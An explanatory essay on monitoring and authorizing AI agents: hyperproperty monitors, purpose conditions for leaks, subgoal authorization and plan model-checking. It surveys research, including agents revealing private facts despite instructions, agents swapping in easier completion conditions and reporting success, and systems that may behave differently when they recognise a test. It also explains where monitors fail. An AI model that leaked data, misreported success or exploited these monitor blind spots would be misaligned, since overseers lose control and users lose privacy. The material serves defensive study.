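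Messages between agents can be evidence of a shared goal. If agents communicate through a tool, every message is an action that a check can examine, although the wording may be innocent or ambiguous. The check can't forbid all shared goals, because people often use several agents so that they will work together. It has to compare the goal with what the principals authorized.

### Can a check recover intent from an action?

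Fatmi argues that if a proposal's meaning is unclear, no step after Faramesh translates it into the standard form can recover that meaning. The reasoning also applies to a clear purpose that the translation discards. Let *I*₁ and *I*₂ be proposals with different purposes but the same standard form *A*. Faramesh is designed to produce such matches so that an agent cannot evade a rule by rewording its request. If the policy *P* and the state *S* are also the same, Faramesh computes *B*(*A*, *P*, *S*) both times, so it must give the same answer. A cleverer policy would not change this, because *A* no longer contains the information that distinguished the two purposes.

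The argument is valid, but it applies only to information that the standard form discards and the check cannot get elsewhere. The check can get some discarded information from the state, because agents with different purposes will often have done different things beforehand.

Suppose one request in 100 to take servers offline belongs to a plan to bring the service down. If the request itself contains no further evidence, the probability of such a plan is 1%. But the state shows that four other agents took servers offline in the last minute. Suppose this precedes half of the requests that belong to a plan, but only one in 1,000 ordinary requests. The probability then becomes:

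(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 83%

These figures are invented, and in practice a power fault could make ten honest agents act at the same time. Still, a probability this high would be a good reason to defer the request and ask a human.

The standard form is also a design choice. An operator could use its existing context field to record the repair job for which an agent needs a server. Two otherwise identical requests would then have different forms if only one belonged to an approved job. The job number should come from the system that assigns repairs, because an agent could invent one. Similarly, Faramesh discards agents' explanations because they are neither stable nor authoritative. A separate program could still read those explanations before the translation and treat them as evidence rather than fact.

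One of Fatmi's own cases has the same limit. A notice to a customer and a bulk advertisement may use identical calls to an email tool, and Fatmi claims that a system without the standard form could not tell them apart. But if the calls and their effects are identical, the standard form has to be identical too. An ordinary check on the call could detect a difference in the number of recipients. Translation into the standard form helps only if it preserves reliable information about purpose that was not in the call.

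It is also possible to look for changes in the behaviour of a whole group. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose a statistic that compares the observed mix of decisions with the expected one:

*M*₂ = 1 − *D*(*observed*, *expected*) / log 2

*D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *M*₂ is 1 when the two mixes are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common.

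They tested *M*₂ in 200 simulated episodes, half of which included a change in behaviour. In that half, the mix of harmless actions changed first, and prohibited actions became common only later. *M*₂ typically gave a warning 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 steps for a monitor that counted prohibited actions. The simulation favours *M*₂ because the harmless actions always change first. The paper warns that the statistic can miss harms that leave the monitored mix unchanged, and agents with a shared goal could cause such harm by doing routine work at the wrong moment. Even a complete record of one run may not reveal a violation of purpose, since some are visible only across runs.

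### Who is responsible for a joint outcome?

When agents do cause harm together, somebody may have to answer for it. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present a theorem about when it is possible to divide responsibility among individual humans and AI agents. The theorem concerns who bears responsibility for an outcome, so it does not limit what a check can prevent. It asks for a division that meets four conditions:

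- Attributability: an agent bears responsibility only if its action changed the probability of the outcome.
- Foreseeability: an agent's share is no larger than the probability of the outcome, given what the agent knew and did.
- Non-vacuity: at least one agent has more than a trivial share.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to systems with a feedback loop that includes both humans and AI agents, such as a doctor who reviews a model's advice and sends corrections back to it. Each AI agent in such a loop gets two scores between 0 and 1. One measures how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Multiplying them gives the agent's autonomy. Let *a* be the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in these loops, and *n* the number of members in the smallest loop. According to the theorem,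 no division meets all four conditions if:

*a* > 1 − 1/*n*

The proof has four steps:

1. Some outcome depends only on the members of the smallest loop, so by attributability only they can be responsible for it.
2. A lemma states that no member can foresee this outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*, because it depends on choices by others that the member cannot predict.
3. By foreseeability, the members' shares therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*).
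4. Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if *n*(1 − *a*) is less than 1.

In a modelled trading system whose smallest loop has three members, the threshold for *a* is about 0.667. When *a* is 0.621, the shares of responsibility can add up to as much as 1.137, more than the required total of 1. If the trading agents become more autonomous and *a* rises to 0.700, the shares can add up to at most 0.9, and nobody is responsible for the remaining 10%.

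The theorem assumes that each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of a human-approved part and an autonomous part, and that the feedback settles into a single stable state. It also assumes faithfulness, meaning that an agent can at least partly foresee an outcome if and only if its action affects that outcome.

Even with these assumptions, the lemma in step 2 cannot be true in general. Suppose a system consists only of a three-member loop with *a* = 0.7, and the possible outcomes are "outage" and "no outage". The lemma applies to both, so each member can give each outcome a probability of at most 0.3, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. The mistake is to infer that an agent considers an outcome unlikely because it cannot predict what the others will do. An agent may know very little about the others and still have good reason to expect an outage.

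The four conditions can also conflict without any AI agents. If an engineer working alone takes a 5% risk of an outage and the outage happens, foreseeability limits the engineer's share to 5%, while completeness requires 100%. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that a suitable division always exists below their threshold, but their proof assumes that the agents' probabilities add up to at least 1. The conflict in this example comes from the low probability of the outage, not from anyone's autonomy.

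The ten agents and their servers are another difficult case. If one agent had left its ten servers running, the service would still have been far below the 60 it needed. With the others' actions fixed, no single agent changed the outcome, so attributability gives every agent a share of zero. The theorem avoids such cases by assuming faithfulness. But a legal test that the paper cites in support of attributability gives a more sensible answer. Under that test, an action is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Any five of the ten requests were enough to cause the outage, and each was necessary to its set of five, so all ten agents count as causes.

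Tibebu and Shemtaga also report confirming the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems. Their program used the theorem's own formula to calculate how much responsibility remained unassigned, so the result could hardly have been different. They acknowledge that the experiments test only the model's internal consistency. They did not measure the autonomy of any deployed system.

They suggest assigning responsibility to groups as an alternative, and note that courts can already hold several defendants liable for one indivisible harm. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues would instead name the people responsible for each control in advance, from the staff who run the agents to the board. That would suit the server outage because, although each agent stayed within its limit, somebody allowed ten agents to remove 10% each without limiting the total. If the company used Faramesh, it could check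 the decision records to see which version of the policy had permitted the requests, then find out who had approved that version.

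## When must a monitor compare whole runs?

A decision record shows what each agent did and which policy permitted it. It may not show whether confidential information influenced a choice that the agent was free to make. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, illustrate this with an assistant that schedules meetings. The user asks it to find a time for a team meeting. It may tell others when the user is free or busy, but not why. Compare two runs:

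| | Run *a* | Run *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Find a time for a team meeting | The same |
| Free slots | 10 and 11 | 10 and 11 |
| Reason another slot is busy | An ordinary meeting | A confidential interview |
| Slot the assistant offers | 10 | 11 |

In both runs the assistant reads the calendar, works out the free slots and sends a proposal. It has permission for every action, and the slot it offers is free. Before the offer, the runs differ only in the reason for the busy slot, so unless the assistant chooses at random, that reason must have changed the offer. A colleague who knew this pattern could infer the interview from an offer of slot 11.

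### Rules about runs and rules about systems

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a trace property as a set of acceptable runs. The rule that every operation must lie within the requester's rights is a trace property, because you can judge each run without knowing about any other. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, where each system is represented by the set of all runs it can produce, so whether a run is acceptable can depend on which other runs are possible.

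The classic example is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. It requires that the commands of high-clearance users have no effect on what low-clearance users observe. Two runs can prove a violation if the low-clearance users do the same things in both but observe different results. A hyperproperty is *k*-safety if every violation can be proved with at most *k* finite runs. Noninterference in this form is 2-safety, and an ordinary safety property is 1-safety.

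Whether a monitor must compare runs depends partly on what we choose to count as one run. Clarkson and Schneider point out that a limit on the average response time within each run is a trace property, while a limit on the average across all runs is a hyperproperty. Similarly, a monitor checking the bank's approval rates must compare runs if each loan decision is a separate run, but it needs only running totals if it treats the bank's whole history as one run.

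This works less well for the scheduling assistant, because the run needed for comparison may never have happened. If the calendar contained an interview, the history does not show what the assistant would have offered if the interview had been an ordinary meeting.

### The purpose condition

Pandey and colleagues express the assistant's duty as a condition on *S*, the set of all its possible runs. For a run *t*, *low*(*t*) stands for the request and other inputs that are not sensitive, *hi*(*t*) for the sensitive context the assistant may read, and *obs*(*t*) for what it discloses. Two functions come from the policy:

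- *D* extracts the part of the sensitive context that the purpose authorizes the assistant to use. Here, that is whether each slot is free or busy.
- *α* extracts the features of a disclosure that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered, any reason given, the level of detail and the recipient.

The condition is that for all runs *t* and *t*′ in *S*:

if *low*(*t*) = *low*(*t*′) and *D*(*hi*(*t*)) = *D*(*hi*(*t*′)), then *α*(*obs*(*t*)) = *α*(*obs*(*t*′))

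If two runs have the same ordinary inputs and the same authorized information, the condition requires their disclosures to be the same in every respect that matters to the policy. Runs *a* and *b* have the same request and the same free slots but different offers, so an assistant that can produce both violates the condition.

Choosing *D* and *α* takes human judgement. If *α* ignored which slot the assistant offers, the condition would allow this leak. If *α* kept every word of the message, harmless rewording would count as a violation.

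### Why a single run cannot prove a violation

The proof that no monitor of single runs can enforce the condition without false alarms is short:

1. Take any run *t*, and imagine an assistant that can produce only *t*.
2. The only comparison possible is between *t* and itself. Its disclosure is the same as itself, so this assistant satisfies the condition.
3. A monitor that flags *t* would therefore raise a false alarm about this assistant.
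4. The same is true of every run, so a monitor that never raises a false alarm can never flag anything.

The proof holds however the monitor makes its decisions, so a more capable model or a more detailed record of the run would not help. The result is an instance of Schneider's requirement that whether a run satisfies an enforceable policy must depend on that run alone.

However, "no false alarms" is a demanding standard because the monitor must accept any run that some conceivable assistant could have produced innocently, even if the owner knows that the actual assistant works differently. If the company requires the assistant to offer the earliest free slot, a check on a single run can reject slot 11 when slot 10 is free. The reason a slot is busy can then no longer influence the offer.

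Pandey and colleagues prove in their second theorem that checking the whole policy requires comparing runs if the other rules still permit two different disclosures for the same authorized information. If those rules leave no such freedom, checking single runs is enough. But rules that strict also prevent the company from making harmless choices, such as offering slot 11 because the user prefers it.

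A single run can also provide evidence without proof. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, measures a monitor by its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violations it blocks and the share of clean runs it approves. Guessing scores 50%. For any monitor of single runs:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ *TV*

*TV* is the total variation distance between the records of clean runs and those of violating runs. It is 0 if both kinds of run produce the same records equally often, and 1 if no record could come from both. In one of Xu's tests with *TV* = 1, the leak was as obvious as a blood group where a delivery address should be. A 20-line program caught every case, but nine language models averaged only 60.9%. When Xu told seven of them to check whether the value was of the right kind, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. A monitor can therefore miss a leak that is visible in a single run,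 and better instructions can partly correct this. At *TV* = 0, instructions cannot help, because a run's record gives no evidence of whether the run was clean.

### Random behaviour makes comparison a matter of statistics

An assistant built on a language model may make different offers even when all its inputs are the same. Taken literally, the purpose condition would rule out an assistant that tosses a coin to choose between slots 10 and 11, although the coin toss reveals nothing. For random agents, Pandey and colleagues therefore require instead that, given the ordinary inputs and the authorized information, the probability of each disclosure must not depend on the rest of the sensitive context.

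Suppose a safe assistant offers slot 10 half the time, whatever the reason for the busy slot. A leaky assistant offers it 50% of the time when the reason is an ordinary meeting and 60% of the time when it is an interview. If you run each assistant once with each reason, its two offers will differ half the time. Different offers in two runs therefore no longer prove a leak.

The monitor has to compare frequencies instead. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the leak, it would need about 390 runs with each reason to tell 50% from 60%, and about 39,000 to tell 50% from 51%. Xu proves that, in general, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to 1/*ε*², where *ε* is the difference in probability. No finite number of runs can rule out every smaller difference.

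When behaviour is random, a check can also create a leak by refusing actions. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs do not depend on the secret, but they do if you remove every run except those that output the secret bit. Similarly, suppose the assistant tosses a coin, and a check blocks slot 10 whenever the calendar contains an interview, to leave time for preparation. An offer of slot 10 then reveals that there is no interview. Removing runs can therefore break this requirement, although it never breaks a safety property.

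### Searching for violations with AL-SYNTH

Pandey and colleagues also built AL-SYNTH, a program that searches for permitted behaviour that breaks a policy. The user supplies the policy, a model of the tools and a description of what the monitor can observe. AL-SYNTH uses a logic solver, not a language model, to find the shortest example that passes every local check and breaks the policy without the monitor detecting it.

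To check the purpose condition, AL-SYNTH places two copies of the model side by side, requires both to have the same ordinary inputs and authorized information, and looks for different disclosures. Clarkson and Schneider prove that this technique, called self-composition, can turn any *k*-safety hyperproperty of one system into an ordinary safety property of *k* copies. In the scheduling model, AL-SYNTH found runs *a* and *b*.

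The team sorted authorization failures into eight classes and monitors into nine levels, according to what they can observe. The strongest level that does not compare runs missed only violations of the purpose condition. The solver and an exhaustive search agreed on all 72 combinations of class and level, which is good evidence that the solver works on these small, artificial models but does not show that the models resemble real deployments. *PACE* (2026) also points out that self-composition needs an adequate model of both runs, and that a tool's code may not capture how the agent chooses its inputs.

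Pandey and colleagues also rated six published guardrails for agents, including CaMeL and Fides, which track how data moves through an agent's work. None of them compares runs, so all six miss violations of the purpose condition. The team rated the guardrails from their published designs, without running them, and gave them the benefit of the doubt.

At least one other defence, *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), does compare runs. To detect malicious instructions hidden in web pages or other tool results, it runs the agent a second time with a neutral prompt in place of the user's task. If the agent makes a similar tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the hidden instructions. MELON does not test the purpose condition, but it shows that a defence can compare runs while an agent works.

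### What happened when models judged the runs?

In the main experiment, nine language models judged ten versions of the scheduling example, three times each. When they saw one action at a time, eight never blocked an action. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked at least one action in 3 of 30 trials, but it also did so in 1 of 30 harmless trials. All nine models blocked an obviously forbidden action in all 30 trials, so they were not approving everything. When they saw both runs together, Llama-4-Maverick flagged the violation in 17 of 30 trials, and the other eight models flagged it in all 30.

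The models that approved the separate actions did not overlook anything, because the information they needed was in the other run. The perfect scores on pairs do not show how well the models distinguish a leak from a harmless difference, because Pandey and colleagues do not report how often the models flagged pairs of harmless runs.

Xu tested whether monitors could tell if a reply to one customer contained another customer's data, and scored them by balanced accuracy, which also accounts for false alarms. When asked to imagine a second run and compare it with the first, the monitors scored 50.4%, about the same as guessing. They scored 65.8% when given a real second run, and 90.0% when also given an explicit rule for comparing the two.

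A monitor's accuracy also depends on which parts of the runs it compares. When monitors compared only the field the customer asked about, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but only 1.4% of leaks outside it. When they compared everything, they caught 90.4% of leaks outside that field but also flagged 75.7% of clean replies. This tradeoff makes *α* hard to choose in practice.

Pandey and colleagues tested live agents on a different failure, which a monitor can detect without comparing runs. The user had consented to disclosing a limited total amount of calendar information. Without a guard, an agent running Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that checked whether each action fitted the declared purpose, there were 20 violations in 60 runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a guard that tracked cumulative disclosure, there were none, and that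 guard blocked nothing in 120 harmless runs. An agent running Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, even without a guard. The cumulative guard worked by keeping a running total, as a monitor would for a shared budget, so its success is not evidence about the purpose condition.

### Do agents actually leak in this way?

Pandey and colleagues also audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 80 scheduling episodes, keeping the free slots the same and varying only the hidden reason. They found no leak. An initial analysis had found a significant signal, but only because a program counted a word whose phrasing happened to differ. The raw outputs showed that the model had offered the same slots in both conditions. The 95% confidence interval for the leak rate per episode has an upper limit of 3.7%, so the audit is evidence against frequent leaks on this task but not against rare ones.

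Other tasks gave very different results. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) had agents learn a private fact about the user on one website and then complete a task on another. In one example, an agent learns which trade union the user belongs to and then registers the user for an event. The user has told the agent not to reveal personal details to any website. The agent can complete the task by registering the user through that union, through another organization or without naming one.

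Across six models, agents that had learned a private fact chose the option that revealed it in 61.1% of sessions. They did so in 56.7% of sessions even when they had noted in memory that they must not share the fact. Because some of these choices could reflect a fixed preference, Shahriar and colleagues also ran sessions in which the agent had not learned the fact. The websites in these sessions offered options that matched the secret, whereas slots 10 and 11 in the scheduling audit have no obvious connection with an interview. This may explain part of the difference between the two results. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that content filters, checks on task alignment and information-flow controls all have difficulty detecting leaks through legitimate actions.

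### What carries over to several agents?

Pandey and colleagues' theory and experiments cover one agent at a time, but the proof also works for a group. Let *t* be the combined trace of two agents, one that reads the calendar and one that sends the proposal. A system that can produce only *t* satisfies the purpose condition, so a monitor that receives every action of both agents still cannot flag *t* without risking a false alarm. The monitor would need another run to compare with *t*, and recording both agents' actions in one place does not provide one. The same applies to the requirement that the staff schedule reveal nothing about salaries.

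A monitor can check for mutual exclusion, deadlock or more than 40 offline servers using records from a single run, though those records may come from several agents.

The terminology can make this distinction easy to miss. *Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties* (2024) studies sets of traces in which each trace belongs to a location. If each agent is a location with its own trace, even "never both offline" becomes a rule about several traces. A monitor can still check this rule by joining the two agents' traces, because both actually occurred. Checking the purpose condition requires a run with a different secret, which joining existing records cannot produce.

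Comparing runs is also harder with several agents, because the order in which they act can change from run to run and alter the result without any leak. Clarkson and Schneider consider such variation acceptable if secret information cannot influence the order. A monitor would have to keep the order fixed or collect enough runs to average out its effect.

Untrusted data can influence a group in a similar way. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents and acknowledges that untrusted data can still determine which branch of an approved plan they follow. The choice of branch can change what outsiders observe, even if the agents stay within the plan.

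### The options that remain

Pandey and colleagues conclude that an owner who wants to detect violations of the purpose condition must accept false alarms, audit the agent offline, or compare runs while it works. An owner can also prevent violations by withholding the unauthorized information.

If the assistant could disclose nothing after reading a confidential reason, it would be nearly useless for scheduling. Information-flow controls have a similar problem. *SPA* (2026) explains that Fides gives the agent's current context a label that combines the labels of everything the agent has seen, so one confidential entry can restrict whatever follows. Requiring the earliest free slot would limit the assistant less, but it works only when someone can specify the right choice in advance.

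In an offline audit, the owner runs the agent on test calendars that differ only in the confidential reasons. The owner can collect many runs without delaying real users. But the result applies only to the model and tasks in the audit, so a new model needs a new audit. Xu also warns that a system that can recognize a test may behave differently during it.

The monitor could compare runs during use by changing the confidential reason, running the assistant again and comparing the offers before sending one. This requires at least one extra run, and many more if the assistant behaves randomly. Extra runs also need simulated tools if the assistant's actions have real effects, since the company cannot take R1 offline twice to compare the results.

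A monitor that compares stored runs doesn't have to repeat any actions, but the number of pairs grows quickly, with 1,000 runs forming 499,500 pairs. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) reduces the work by skipping comparisons that the rule makes redundant and by storing the shared beginnings of runs only once. According to *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019), many rules of the form "for every run, there is another run that …" cannot be settled by any monitor. One reason is that a matching run may still appear later.

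Withholding the information is the most reliable option when the task does not require it. If the assistant receives only the free and busy times, the confidential reasons cannot influence its offer. Pandey and colleagues compare this with secure multi-execution, a technique that runs a program separately for each level of secrecy. This approach can require an extra run, and the assistant cannot use the reasons helpfully, for example by leaving time to prepare for an interview.

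With several agents, the company could let agent 1 read the full calendar and give agent 2 only the free and busy times. The restriction has to cover every route between them. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, found that ordinary coordination passed protected information to agents not permitted to receive it. Their filter, which checks whether each recipient may have the information, reduced unauthorized disclosure from 96.7% to 29.25% and preserved 94.1% of authorized disclosures. In 95.5% of the remaining unauthorized disclosures, the filter failed to recognize the protected information.

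In the calendar example, a fixed program could avoid this recognition problem by copying only the free and busy times to agent 2. If agent 1 wrote the summary instead, it could leave out slot 10 because of the interview, and agent 2 would then pass on the leak without receiving the reason.

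## What does authorizing plans add?

A plan-level control examines a whole set or sequence of proposed actions before they begin. It therefore requires much more advance information than the banker's algorithm, which requires only each agent's maximum claim.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 submit their maintenance plans at 6 p.m. Each plan has three steps: take the replica offline, install the update and bring the replica back. The six steps can interleave in 20 orders, and in 18 of them both replicas are offline at some point. The other two are safe because one agent finishes before the other starts. A check that receives both plans can detect this conflict in the evening and require agent 2 to wait. The maintenance slot prevents the same outage, but it reveals the conflict only during the night, when one agent requests a slot that the other holds.

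### From an approved task to an approved subgoal

An agent on a long job rarely has a complete plan at the start. It takes a step, reads the result and sets itself a new subgoal. In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose requiring authorization for every such change to the plan, as well as for every action.

In their example, an agent is repairing a failed deployment. It may select a release that nobody has reviewed, record a review, and route production traffic to the selected release. Let *u* be true when the agent has selected an unreviewed release, and *p* when production traffic goes to the selected release. The task forbids *u* ∧ *p* unless the review has come first. Compare two runs:

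- Safe: select the release, record the review, route the traffic.
- Drifted: select the release, route the traffic.

All the actions are on the agent's list of permitted actions, and the last one is the same in both runs. A check that considers only the current action must therefore treat both runs alike. The proposed system distinguishes them as follows:

1. **The principal approves a root task.** This is a structured contract, not a piece of prose. It fixes the permitted sequences of actions, the forbidden states, the resources the agent may use, its outstanding obligations (here, the review) and what must be true at the end. A language model may draft the contract, but the principal or a trusted service has to approve it.
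2. **The agent proposes a subgoal.** It submits the sequences of actions that the subgoal could lead to, along with its resources, obligations and completion condition. It also attaches a witness, which is evidence in a form that a program can check.
3. **A separate checker tests the proposal.** Only the answer "Allow" activates the subgoal. The other answers are "Deny", "Indeterminate", when the checker cannot settle the matter, and "Reauthorize", when the policy or a relevant fact has changed since the agent prepared its evidence.
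4. **The system checks each action again when it takes effect.** The agent first reserves its next action. The system confirms that the subgoal is still current and that the action belongs to one of the remaining sequences. It then carries out exactly the reserved action and updates the history, the state and the remaining sequences in one atomic step.

The main condition in step 3 is:

*K*_new ⊆ *K*_parent ∩ *t*⁻¹*L*

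*K*_new is the set of action sequences that the change could produce, and *K*_parent is the set that the parent goal still allows. *L* is the set of sequences that the root task permits, *t* is what the agent has done so far, and *t*⁻¹*L* is what the root task still permits after *t*. So both the parent goal and the root task must allow everything the agent might do under the new subgoal. The checker also confirms that no sequence reaches a forbidden state, that the subgoal claims no extra resources and drops no obligation, and that completing it would satisfy the parent goal.

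In the drifted run, the agent has selected the release and proposes to route the traffic without a review. It also replaces the parent's completion condition with "production responds". The checker rejects the proposal because routing is not a permitted continuation at this point, and because the easier condition does not imply the original one. In the safe run, the agent proposes a review followed by routing, and the checker allows it.

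The matched pair does not show that plans are necessary, because an ordinary rule on the routing action can distinguish the two runs if the state *S* records whether the selected release has been reviewed. Zhu and Wang's formal result about the pair covers only checks that keep no history. Checking the subgoal does allow an earlier refusal, and it protects the completion condition. Without that protection, an agent could replace a difficult task with an easier one and report success without taking any forbidden action.

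### Running approved subgoals in parallel

Two subgoals that each fit the root task can still break it together, so approving both does not permit the agents to run them in parallel. Each accepted change to the plan makes the other branches' evidence out of date, and they must renew it before they can act. To run branches in parallel, the agent must request an explicit join, specifying the subgoals, any required order between them and the work that remains afterwards. The checker then checks every order in which the actions could interleave.

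If the company put both replica updates under one root task, the checker would deny a join request that didn't specify an order, because 18 of the 20 possible orders cause an outage. If the request required agent 1 to finish before agent 2 starts, only one order would remain, and the checker could allow the join. The second check would then enforce that order by blocking agent 2 from shutting down R2 until R1 was back.

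For plans with *ℓ*₁, …, *ℓ*ₘ steps and no required order between them, the number of interleavings is:

(*ℓ*₁ + … + *ℓ*ₘ)! / (*ℓ*₁! × … × *ℓ*ₘ!)

This number grows quickly. Two ten-step plans have 184,756 interleavings, and three have about 5.55 trillion. At a million orders per second, checking the three plans would take about 64 days. Zhu and Wang's prototype allows at most 256 different sequences in a joined goal. Two five-step plans whose steps all differ have 252 interleavings, so they fit. Two such six-step plans have 924, so the prototype would return "Indeterminate" and the work could not go ahead in parallel.

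A required order between steps reduces the count, and so does independence. Two steps are independent if neither can enable or block the other and both orders lead to the same state. For example, it makes no difference whether agent 1 reads R1's log before or after agent 2 downloads the update for R2. If the rule also doesn't depend on anything that changes between the two steps, the checker only needs to examine one of the two orders. This technique is called partial-order reduction, and Zhu and Wang expect larger deployments to need it or a specialized solver.

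This can greatly reduce the number of orders the checker has to consider. Suppose two agents each have a ten-step plan, and the only steps that affect the company's rule are going offline and coming back online, which appear once in each plan. If the other eight steps in each plan are independent of everything the other agent does, the checker has to consider only the possible orders of the remaining four steps. There are six of these, compared with 184,756 for all twenty steps.

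A checker can also examine states instead of orders. If the state depends only on how many steps each agent has completed, two ten-step plans have 11 × 11 = 121 possible states and three have 1,331. This doesn't work when the order affects the result, such as when both agents keep overwriting the same configuration file. Both shortcuts also require an accurate description of what each tool does. If the descriptions omit disk use, two agents that write to different files appear independent even though they can fill a disk they share.

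### What did the tests of subgoal authorization find?

Zhu and Wang tested the system on 48 pairs of cases. Each pair had a benign case and a drifted case with the same task, starting state and tools, but the two differed in a change to the plan or in the order of actions. The table compares the full system with three simpler checks. All four completed every benign case.

| Check | Drifted cases carried through | Drifted cases that reached a forbidden state |
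|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | 44 of 48 | 33 |
| Declared purpose of each step | 39 of 48 | 33 |
| Full proposed sequences and history | 11 of 48 | 0 |
| Full subgoal authorization | 0 of 48 | 0 |

The full system denied 43 drifted cases and suspended the other five until the agent obtained new authorization. In 38 cases it refused before the agent had carried out any protected action, so there was no partial work to undo.

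A simpler check, which compared the proposed sequences and the history with the root task, was enough to avoid every forbidden state. It let through 11 drifted cases, which involved wider access to resources, outdated evidence or, in one case, a join with missing evidence. None of the checks tested kept a history without also receiving the plan, so the results do not measure how much a plan adds to a well-designed check that uses history to judge single actions.

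Zhu and Wang wrote the test cases themselves, including the changes of plan in the half that took their task structure from public benchmarks. No language model proposed the subgoals, so the results don't show how often a real agent would produce an acceptable proposal. Only one of the 48 drifted cases involved a join, the part of the design that matters most for agents working in parallel.

The safety proof has similar limits. It assumes that every protected action passes through the system, that the tool descriptions are correct, and that the vocabulary of states and actions is finite and fixed in advance. It covers only one principal and one root task. If two teams had separately approved the updates of R1 and R2, the system would reject a request to join them.

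### CaMeLoT: testing a plan before it runs

Where an agent can write its whole plan at the start, a program can test the plan before any tool runs. CaMeL, one of the published guardrails mentioned earlier, already has a language model write the plan as a short program based on the user's request. Malicious text that the agent meets later cannot add steps to this program. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a stage between writing the program and running it:

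1. Software translates the program into a finite-state machine, a diagram of its possible steps and branches. Since nobody knows in advance how often a loop will run, the diagram allows it to repeat or end after each round.
2. The software labels the states with facts, such as which tools the agent has already called and whether an argument came from an untrusted source.
3. A model checker tests every path through the diagram against rules in temporal logic.
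4. If a path breaks a rule, the language model receives a description of that path and rewrites the plan. This continues until a plan passes or the permitted attempts run out.

In one example, a user asks an agent that handles security alerts to confirm an alert and then disconnect the affected computer from the network. Disconnecting the computer requires approval. A check on each action would detect the missing approval only at the last step, after a long analysis. CaMeLoT detects it before the analysis begins, and the language model can add a step that requests approval.

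The same method can test for liveness. One rule requires that the agent resolve or escalate every incident ticket that it opens:

**AG** (*open ticket* → **AF** (*resolve* ∨ *escalate*))

**A** means "on every path", while **G** and **F** mean "always" and "eventually", as before. A monitor that can only refuse actions cannot make an agent close a ticket, but a plan check can reject a plan that leaves one open. The result applies only to the plan, so if the agent crashes or the ticket system fails, the ticket stays open even though the plan passed.

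CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans in a test for the security agent, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote the plans by hand and chose rules that CaMeL could not naturally express, so the test demonstrates CaMeLoT's new abilities but is not a fair comparison of the two systems. They also ran four tests with unsafe plans written by a language model, and CaMeLoT caught those too.

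CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of 28 existing CaMeL policies. The other six depend on facts that are unknown before the plan runs, such as who will have access to a shared file. On benchmark tasks, the two systems agreed on whether to allow a plan in 59 of 75 cases. CaMeLoT treats data of uncertain origin as untrusted, so it sometimes blocks a safe plan. Another 22 tasks failed under both systems because the plan did not do what the user had asked, which shows that a bad plan can still satisfy the security rules.

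CaMeLoT tests one agent's plan. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a related system, TraceFix, that uses model checking to look for deadlocks and mutual exclusion failures between agents. TraceFix's agents receive the verified procedure as prompts, whereas CaMeLoT checks the program that actually runs.

### Permissions that last for one request

An owner can also approve the limits of a job without approving its steps. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026), also by Zhu and Wang, describes a gateway that derives a short-lived certificate from the user's request. The certificate states which kinds of action the request justifies, on which records and with what effect. The gateway hides tools the request does not justify and rejects calls the certificate does not cover. The certificate can only narrow the agent's existing permissions.

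Suppose a user asks an agent to find duplicate records, show them and delete the one the user approves. A single certificate for the whole task would let the agent delete records before the user chose one. The gateway therefore first issues a certificate for reading and summarizing. After the user picks a record, the gateway issues a second certificate that lets the agent delete only that record. It also binds the approval to a hash of the exact call, so the agent cannot change the target afterwards.

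In tests with real language models, no unsafe action ran to completion. But the rate of what Zhu and Wang call "unsafe accepted authority" was between 9% and 27%, depending on the model. These were all drafts that had not yet run, so somebody would still have had to reject them. A stricter procedure removed the unsafe drafts but made the system much less useful. The weak point is translating the request into a certificate, because a certificate that is too broad can stay within the agent's permissions and still exceed what the user wanted.

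Like other narrow permissions, these certificates do not prevent actions from causing harm in combination, since one agent could hold a valid certificate for taking R1 offline while another holds one for R2.

### How well do people review plans?

In programming tools, the reviewer is often a person. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent with a planning mode in which it can read files but not change them. The agent writes its plan to a file, and the user approves the plan or asks for a revision. One practitioner quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) recommends reviewing a plan first because a vague request can otherwise lead to a lot of expensive work in the wrong direction.

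*An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined 85 plan files from ten open-source repositories. Of these, 54 contained implementation steps, 46 named files or locations, and 40 covered testing. One repository supplied 66 of the files, so the figures may not be typical. Such a plan helps a reviewer judge one agent's method, but the reviewer would also need a second agent's plan to notice a conflict with that agent's work.

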